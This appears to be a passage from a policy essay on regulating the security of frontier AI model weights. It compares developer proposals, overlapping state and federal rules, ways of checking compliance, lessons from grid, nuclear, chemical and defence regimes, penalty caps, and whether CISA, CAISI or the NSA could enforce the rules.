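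OpenAI made its own proposal in June, which Khan (2026) goes through clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to test frontier models before release. CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI had not finished testing by a deadline. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed their own safety frameworks.

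An audit of this kind would catch a company that broke its promises, but not one that promised too little. This is also the main weakness of California's law, which OpenAI wants to use as a model.

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that "there is no path forward without regulation". These statements show wide support for some kind of rule, but neither Hassabis nor Suleyman committed his company to a particular level of security in his.

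Meta has been more resistant. It refused to sign the EU Code in 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and saying that the Code went beyond the AI Act. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* mentions a letter led by Nvidia that defended open-weight models as a benefit to science. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run such models. An exception for lawfully published weights would address much of this concern.

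The companies have also made voluntary promises. On 29 September several of them signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen point out that the autumn's public appeals had produced no new law by early December.

### Overlapping rules

A developer that sells in Europe and several US states already must follow more than one set of security and reporting rules. Khan notes that the voluntary commitments, the EU Code and the state laws do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. After a single break-in, the developer's security team could spend its first days filling in different forms instead of removing the intruder.

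OpenAI would solve this with preemption, meaning a federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Amodei mostly opposes preemption and wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Anthropic said in June that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

Khan points out that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests that are supposed to replace them. In the meantime, developers might have fewer duties than they have now. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state security rule in force until an equivalent federal one takes effect.

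A bill may still have to preempt state AI laws to pass. LawAI recounts how Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan, and the two produced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. For someone whose priority is protecting model weights, it would make sense to give up weak state rules in exchange for a strong federal duty, but not for a promise of later standards.

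Designation could add to the confusion. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation, call the current critical infrastructure framework "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task". They argue that its boundaries are unclear and that almost anything can fall within it. This is a strong objection to basing security duties on designation, but not to a separate law that defines exactly whom it covers.

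Some duplication is easy to remove. Federal and state agencies could accept the same incident report, and a developer could submit one security plan with short additions for each government. The agencies would need to agree on when a report is due and what counts as an incident, which is harder than designing a shared form.

### Secrecy, outside research and power

Companies have good security reasons to withhold some information, but they can use the same reasons to hide failures. OpenAI's proposal lets developers remove information from public reports to protect security or trade secrets. Khan warns that these categories are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She proposes that each developer file the complete version confidentially with a regulator, who can check what the developer removed.

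Outside researchers could lose direct access to model weights as well as documents. Some studies need that access, for example to trace how a model arrives at an answer. Under SL5, that work has to take place inside a weight enclave. A university researcher who couldn't get clearance or wouldn't accept the monitoring would have to rely on the developer's account or study an open-weight model instead.

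Amodei's proposal for evaluators with the same access as employees would help, but it conflicts slightly with keeping the number of insiders small, because each evaluator is one more person a spy could bribe. A sensible compromise would be to vet a limited number of outsiders, let them work at the secure site, and let them publish their conclusions after a check for genuine secrets. The developer should not have the final say on what counts as a secret, because it could use that power to suppress criticism.

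Secrecy is also common where security is not strict. According to Noahpinion, AI companies publicly disclose very little about the science and practice of AI development, even when they publish their weights. A government could require more openness about test results and incidents while keeping the weights secure, because reporting that a model can help build a weapon does not give anyone a copy of the model.

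The concern about power is harder to resolve. If only a few companies can afford SL5, and only a few people in each can access the best models, those people gain influence that the public can't easily check. Nevo's plan for government-owned sites would transfer some of that influence to the state. Officials might use vetting to exclude critics or foreign-born staff they distrusted, or use a crisis to justify taking control of a model.

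Some security measures make it harder for a company's own leaders to misuse a model. When two people have to approve a change to a model, a single executive can't secretly alter it to serve their own interests. Signed code and good records make such tampering easier to discover. These controls offer little protection if the executive can order both people to approve, or if nobody outside the company sees the records. A law that requires strict secrecy should therefore also give rejected staff a right of appeal, protect employees who report abuses, and let a court or legislature examine how the company and the government use the most powerful models.

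### Who should pay

If society gains more from security than the developer does, there is a case for the public to share the cost. In the earlier worked example, security that cost $1 billion was worth $0.4 billion to the company and $4.4 billion to society. With a grant of a little over $0.6 billion, the company would benefit from buying it. A legal duty would also get the company to buy it, without public money, and a company with tens of billions in revenue could afford to comply. Public funding makes more sense for things that one company can't provide for itself or would not share with its competitors.

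Nevo lists several ways the government could help. Federal research agencies could pay for chips that resist tampering, and the government could release some of its own protective technology to manufacturers. The Defense or Energy Department could build the pilot sites. Start-ups would benefit too, since they could use the same chips.

The government can also compensate developers with faster permits. In the talk *Compute in America*, Datta proposed "special compute zones", where developers that met AI security standards would get quicker approval for their power supply. He also suggested federal loans, tax credits and priority orders for turbines. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, from rebuilding.tech, makes a similar case and argues that the industry spends too little on security.

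Faster approval could be a valuable incentive. On the Carnegie Endowment's figures, opening a 100-megawatt site a year earlier might be worth about $500 million, most of the gap in the worked example. But faster approval can leave less time to examine the effects on local residents and the environment, so they would bear some of the burden. A permit is also hard to revoke once a site is running. The government should make loans and tax credits depend on continued compliance, because otherwise a developer could collect the benefits and then let its security decline.

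Liability protection is a less promising way to offset the cost of compliance. A law could bar lawsuits against a developer that met the security standard if someone stole its model and caused harm. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has asked for protection that broad. Amodei argues that complying with regulation should not protect companies from claims that they failed to take reasonable care, and OpenAI's proposal rejects a blanket exemption.

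Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on liability instead of an approval system. Liability could work fairly well for defective products, because the injured customer knows who made them, but it would work badly for stolen weights. The victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used a stolen model, identify its developer and prove that the developer's poor security allowed the theft, all of which a foreign intelligence agency would try to hide.

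A narrow protection for sharing information is easier to defend. CIRCIA already bars lawsuits over submitting a required report, though a victim can still sue over the incident itself. Congress could extend similar protection to developers that in good faith warn one another about an intruder. The public would give up very little, and companies would lose one of the reasons they give for staying silent.

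## Checking compliance and enforcing the rules

A regulator can find weaknesses in a developer's security but can never fully prove that the developer is secure, so it has to combine several imperfect checks. Experience with older regimes suggests that a company's own account of its security is the least reliable of these. The most informative check of a developer's defenses against foreign intelligence agencies is a long mock attack by government testers. CISA has such testers, but it has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025 and is poorly equipped to take on a new industry.

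### Six ways to check a developer

Suppose a developer has forgotten an old copy of its best model's weights on a server that a contractor can reach.

| Tool | Would it find the forgotten copy? |
|---|---|
| Self-assessment | No, because the developer doesn't know about it |
| Approved security plan | No, because the plan covers only the copies the developer knows about |
| Outside audit | Only if the auditor looks beyond the developer's own list of servers |
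| Government penetration test | Quite possibly, if the testers have enough time |
| Incident report | Only after somebody takes the copy and the developer notices |
| Whistleblower channel | Yes, if an employee knows about it and is willing to speak up |

Self-assessment is poor evidence of compliance, though it is cheap and makes a company read the rules. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US health department relied on it in the early years of HIPAA, the health privacy law. When the department began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

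A regulator learns more from a security plan, because the developer has to explain how its defences would stop a particular attacker. An expert reader can spot a bad design before anyone builds it. But experts disagree about what is sufficient, and staff may not follow the plan. In RAND's illustrative regime for AI, inspectors would visit sites, interview engineers and executives as well as security staff, and compare their findings with the developer's submission.

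Outside auditors check whether a developer's practice matches its plan, but the result depends on their skill and tools. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some scanners used to certify companies missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. An audit also covers a developer's security only at one moment, while the developer's systems change constantly.

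In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into an organisation's systems. Commercial tests typically last two or three months, while CISA's team once spent eight months on a single federal agency. Some government testers can also use classified intelligence to imitate Russian or Chinese hackers.

These tests measure how defenders respond as well as whether an intruder can get in. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, August 2026) describes two CISA tests in which the testers got into both organisations. The water facility quickly isolated them, but the government organisation failed to act on its own alerts. A regulator that recorded only the break-ins would have rated both organisations the same.

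A developer that passes a test may still be vulnerable. Testers normally can't bribe or threaten its employees, and even an eight-month test is short compared with the several years RAND allows an SL5 attacker. Developers may also be reluctant to let government hackers near their secrets, especially if the results could lead to a fine. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which testers and defenders work together openly. That would build trust, but it wouldn't show whether the defenders would notice an unexpected intruder.

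RAND's regime would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to summarise lesser ones every quarter, including how long they took to detect and respond to them. The number of reported incidents is hard to interpret, since a developer that improves its monitoring will probably report more. The regulator should worry most about a large developer that reports no attempted intrusions, since it may be failing to detect them.

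Employees can reveal what a company hides, such as a falsified report. RAND proposes letting them go to the regulator in confidence and prohibiting retaliation against them. This works less well at the highest security levels, where each employee is supposed to see only a small part of the system.

### What went wrong in four older regimes

Four of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied are especially relevant here.

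| Regime | Who checked | Main penalties | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | An industry body, NERC, later backed by a federal regulator | None that NERC could impose until 2005, then penalties for non-compliance | Some companies ignored voluntary standards |
| Nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines, public notices, and suspension or loss of the licence | Much of the strictness came only after an accident |
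| Chemical facilities | CISA | Compulsory plans to fix problems, backed by enforcement powers | Guidance went out of date, then the programme lapsed |
| Defence contractors | The contractors themselves, then outside assessors for many of them | Loss of eligibility for contracts | Contractors attested to protections they didn't have |

The electricity industry set up NERC after a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Its standards were voluntary, and some companies didn't fully follow them. NERC asked Congress for stronger powers, which it got in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. An AI industry body that certified its members could easily have the same problem, and it might take a disaster to fix it. Even after the grid's standards became compulsory, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which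 audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2019 that those on cybersecurity still left out some recognised good practice.

Nuclear regulators have the strongest position, because no company can run a plant without a licence. Operators report performance figures and security events, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its inspectors efficiently by sending more of them to plants with repeated or serious problems. An AI regulator could copy this method, but it couldn't threaten to withdraw a licence unless Congress first required one.

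The chemical programme set 18 security outcomes and let each facility propose its own way of achieving them. This suited a varied industry, but reviewers found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. The programme also screened people seeking access to facilities and identified at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. This compulsory screening ended when Congress let the programme lapse in 2023. A law on AI security should therefore stay in force until Congress votes to end it.

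The defence contractors show most clearly why self-attestation is risky. They had agreed to protect the sensitive military information they handled, but a 2019 audit of a sample found that some lacked multi-factor login, which RAND expects for sensitive accounts even at SL1. The Defense Department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they can win certain contracts. Small firms complain that the cost keeps them out of defence work.

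These cases are better evidence about compliance than about security. Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which regime protected its industry best, because too little information about breaches and defences is public.

### What a developer would pay

RAND's regime begins with a corrective action plan instead of a fine. A developer might have 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one, with monthly meetings to check progress. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could impose civil penalties:

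| Violation | Example | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documentation, or late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 for each infraction |
| Significant | Repeated failure to put core security controls in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failures, wilful negligence or compromised sensitive systems | From $10 million, plus a daily amount such as $5 million until the developer fixes the problem |

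Total fines would be capped, for example at 2 per cent of yearly revenue. A developer that earned $20 billion a year would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days of a critical violation. That may be too little to persuade it to buy the security. In the earlier worked example, doing so left the company $0.6 billion worse off, so a fine would have to exceed that amount even if the company was certain to be caught. For a developer with revenue of $65 billion, the cap would be $1.3 billion, which would be enough if the chance of paying it in full was above about 46 per cent.

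For small developers, the ceiling on penalties can be too low. A start-up with $30 million in revenue could never owe more than $600,000, however dangerous its model was.

The regulator could also publish the names of developers that broke the rules and suspend the training or release of models. Suspension is probably the stronger threat, since Anthropic's chief executive considers even a six-week delay very substantial. But stopping a training run would not secure weights that are already badly protected. The regulator also needs the power to make a developer disconnect a vulnerable system immediately, because a thief with a fast connection could copy the weights in half an hour, long before a 30-day deadline.

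### Signs that the checks are failing

A developer can meet every requirement on a compliance checklist and still be easy to steal from. The regulator should suspect this if the developer responds to most audit findings by rewriting its policies, or if it does well in audits but badly in mock attacks.

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. OpenAI's proposal for yearly audits has this weakness, as would a certification scheme run by the industry. It would be a warning sign if a developer changed auditors after a critical report, or if an auditor's clients almost never failed. The regulator could assign auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and have its own staff repeat a few audits.

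Standards can go out of date much faster in AI than they did in the chemical industry. A standard needs revision if testers keep getting in by methods it doesn't cover, or if most developers need exemptions to use current equipment. Scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months for the list of minimum controls, would help more than a general promise to keep the standard current.

A regulator without enough staff may look busy while checking very little. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but its enforcement office was at one point down to 60 investigators, or one for every 17,000 organisations. FedRAMP took so long to approve cloud providers that some agencies used unapproved services. The signs of this problem are growing backlogs and plans approved without a site visit.

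### Whether CISA could do the job

CISA now shows several of these signs. Nearly 1,000 employees have left or lost their jobs since President Trump returned to office (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the GAO to examine the effect. Later that month, CISA ended six kinds of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, which were part of the help that designation is supposed to bring. CISA called the assessments redundant, but Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reported that concerns about workload had prompted the decision.

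CISA is trying to rebuild its staff. In the spring it planned to hire more than 300 people, and in June the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said the agency was "about half-staffed" and promised to refill about 600 posts. Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* that by September it had selected about 250 recruits, who were waiting for security clearances. They would replace roughly a quarter of the people who left.

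The administration's proposed 2027 budget would instead cut the agency's funding. McKay puts the proposed funding at $386 million below the 2025 level, while Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports a cut of as much as $707 million and 766 posts. The two figures probably use different baselines. Congress may approve a smaller cut, as it did when the administration asked for a $495 million reduction and got about $300 million. But the agency can't easily recruit specialists while the White House is proposing to eliminate jobs there.

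CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that a senator from each party plans to block the current nominee, Michael LoSapio. Matishak (2026) reports in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* that LoSapio told senators he would give them an analysis of the agency's gaps.

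Testing the leading developers would not take many people. If six developers each underwent an eight-month mock attack every year, the 48 months of work would occupy four full-time teams, or 40 people if each team had ten. Even a smaller CISA could find 40 posts, but it would have more trouble filling them with people who could convincingly imitate a foreign intelligence agency, since the developers could pay them much more. Mitch and colleagues report that government efficiency reviews in early 2025 also shrank CISA's existing team of testers.

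CISA also has a gap in AI expertise. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, the agency never replaced its chief AI officer after she left in 2025 and wasn't among the agencies with initial access to Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic did brief it on the model.

Even with more staff, it would be unclear whether CISA should enforce the rules. LoSapio compared CISA to the 911 emergency line, and companies may be slower to call for help if the agency that answers can fine them. Jen Easterly, a former director, often stressed that CISA did not intend to become a regulator. It did enforce the chemical rules, so it can both help companies and regulate them, but a developer would want to know which part of the agency would see its request for help.

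### CAISI and the NSA as alternatives

Under RAND's regime, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would check compliance and enforce the rules. Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator with its own inspectors, and a five-member, Senate-confirmed board would oversee major decisions. CAISI already tests models by agreement with developers, so it knows the companies and the technology. But measuring what a model can do is different work from finding out whether somebody can steal it. CAISI would need new legal powers and many new staff, and developers might cooperate less freely with its voluntary tests once it could punish them.

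The NSA has the most relevant skills for SL4 and above. It knows how foreign intelligence agencies work because it competes with them, and it already offers defence contractors free penetration tests and threat intelligence. A frontier developer with defence contracts might qualify for this help now. But the NSA is a spy agency, and a developer's foreign customers may not want it to have access to the systems that process their data. Much of its work would also be secret, so the public would struggle to tell whether it was being too harsh or too lenient. Military testing teams have long had trouble keeping staff and meeting demand, so the NSA might not have people to spare.

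Splitting the work between agencies would probably work best. CAISI could approve plans, send inspectors and impose penalties, while the NSA could test the security of the developers whose models most need protection from state attackers. CISA could receive incident reports and warn other companies. But the law should make one agency responsible for deciding whether a developer complies, or each might assume that another had checked. It should also fund the work directly, perhaps through a levy on covered developers, so that the checks don't depend on annual budget disputes.

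### The regulator's files as a target

Under RAND's proposal, one agency would collect each developer's security plans, network scans, test results and quarterly reports. A thief could use these records together to learn which defences were weakest and how long an intrusion was likely to go unnoticed. A spy service might find the agency easier to break into than the six developers it regulated.

In January 2024, about six months after the compulsory programme had lapsed, an intruder entered the CISA online system that held chemical facilities' vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA notified the facilities that year. It found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, but couldn't rule out unauthorised access to it.

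The regulator could limit what attackers might steal from it by collecting less information while still checking compliance. Inspectors could read the most sensitive plans at the developer's site and take away only their conclusions. The regulator could delete raw scans once the developer had fixed the problems, and store each company's records separately. It would need to protect whatever it kept against the same attackers that developers have to withstand, and an outside team should test that protection.

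RAND proposes that the regulator publish a yearly summary of common weaknesses without naming developers, but the industry has so few companies that readers could often guess which one was meant. The regulator should wait to describe a weakness publicly until the developer has fixed it or a deadline has passed. The deadline would prevent a developer from keeping a failure secret by leaving the repair unfinished.
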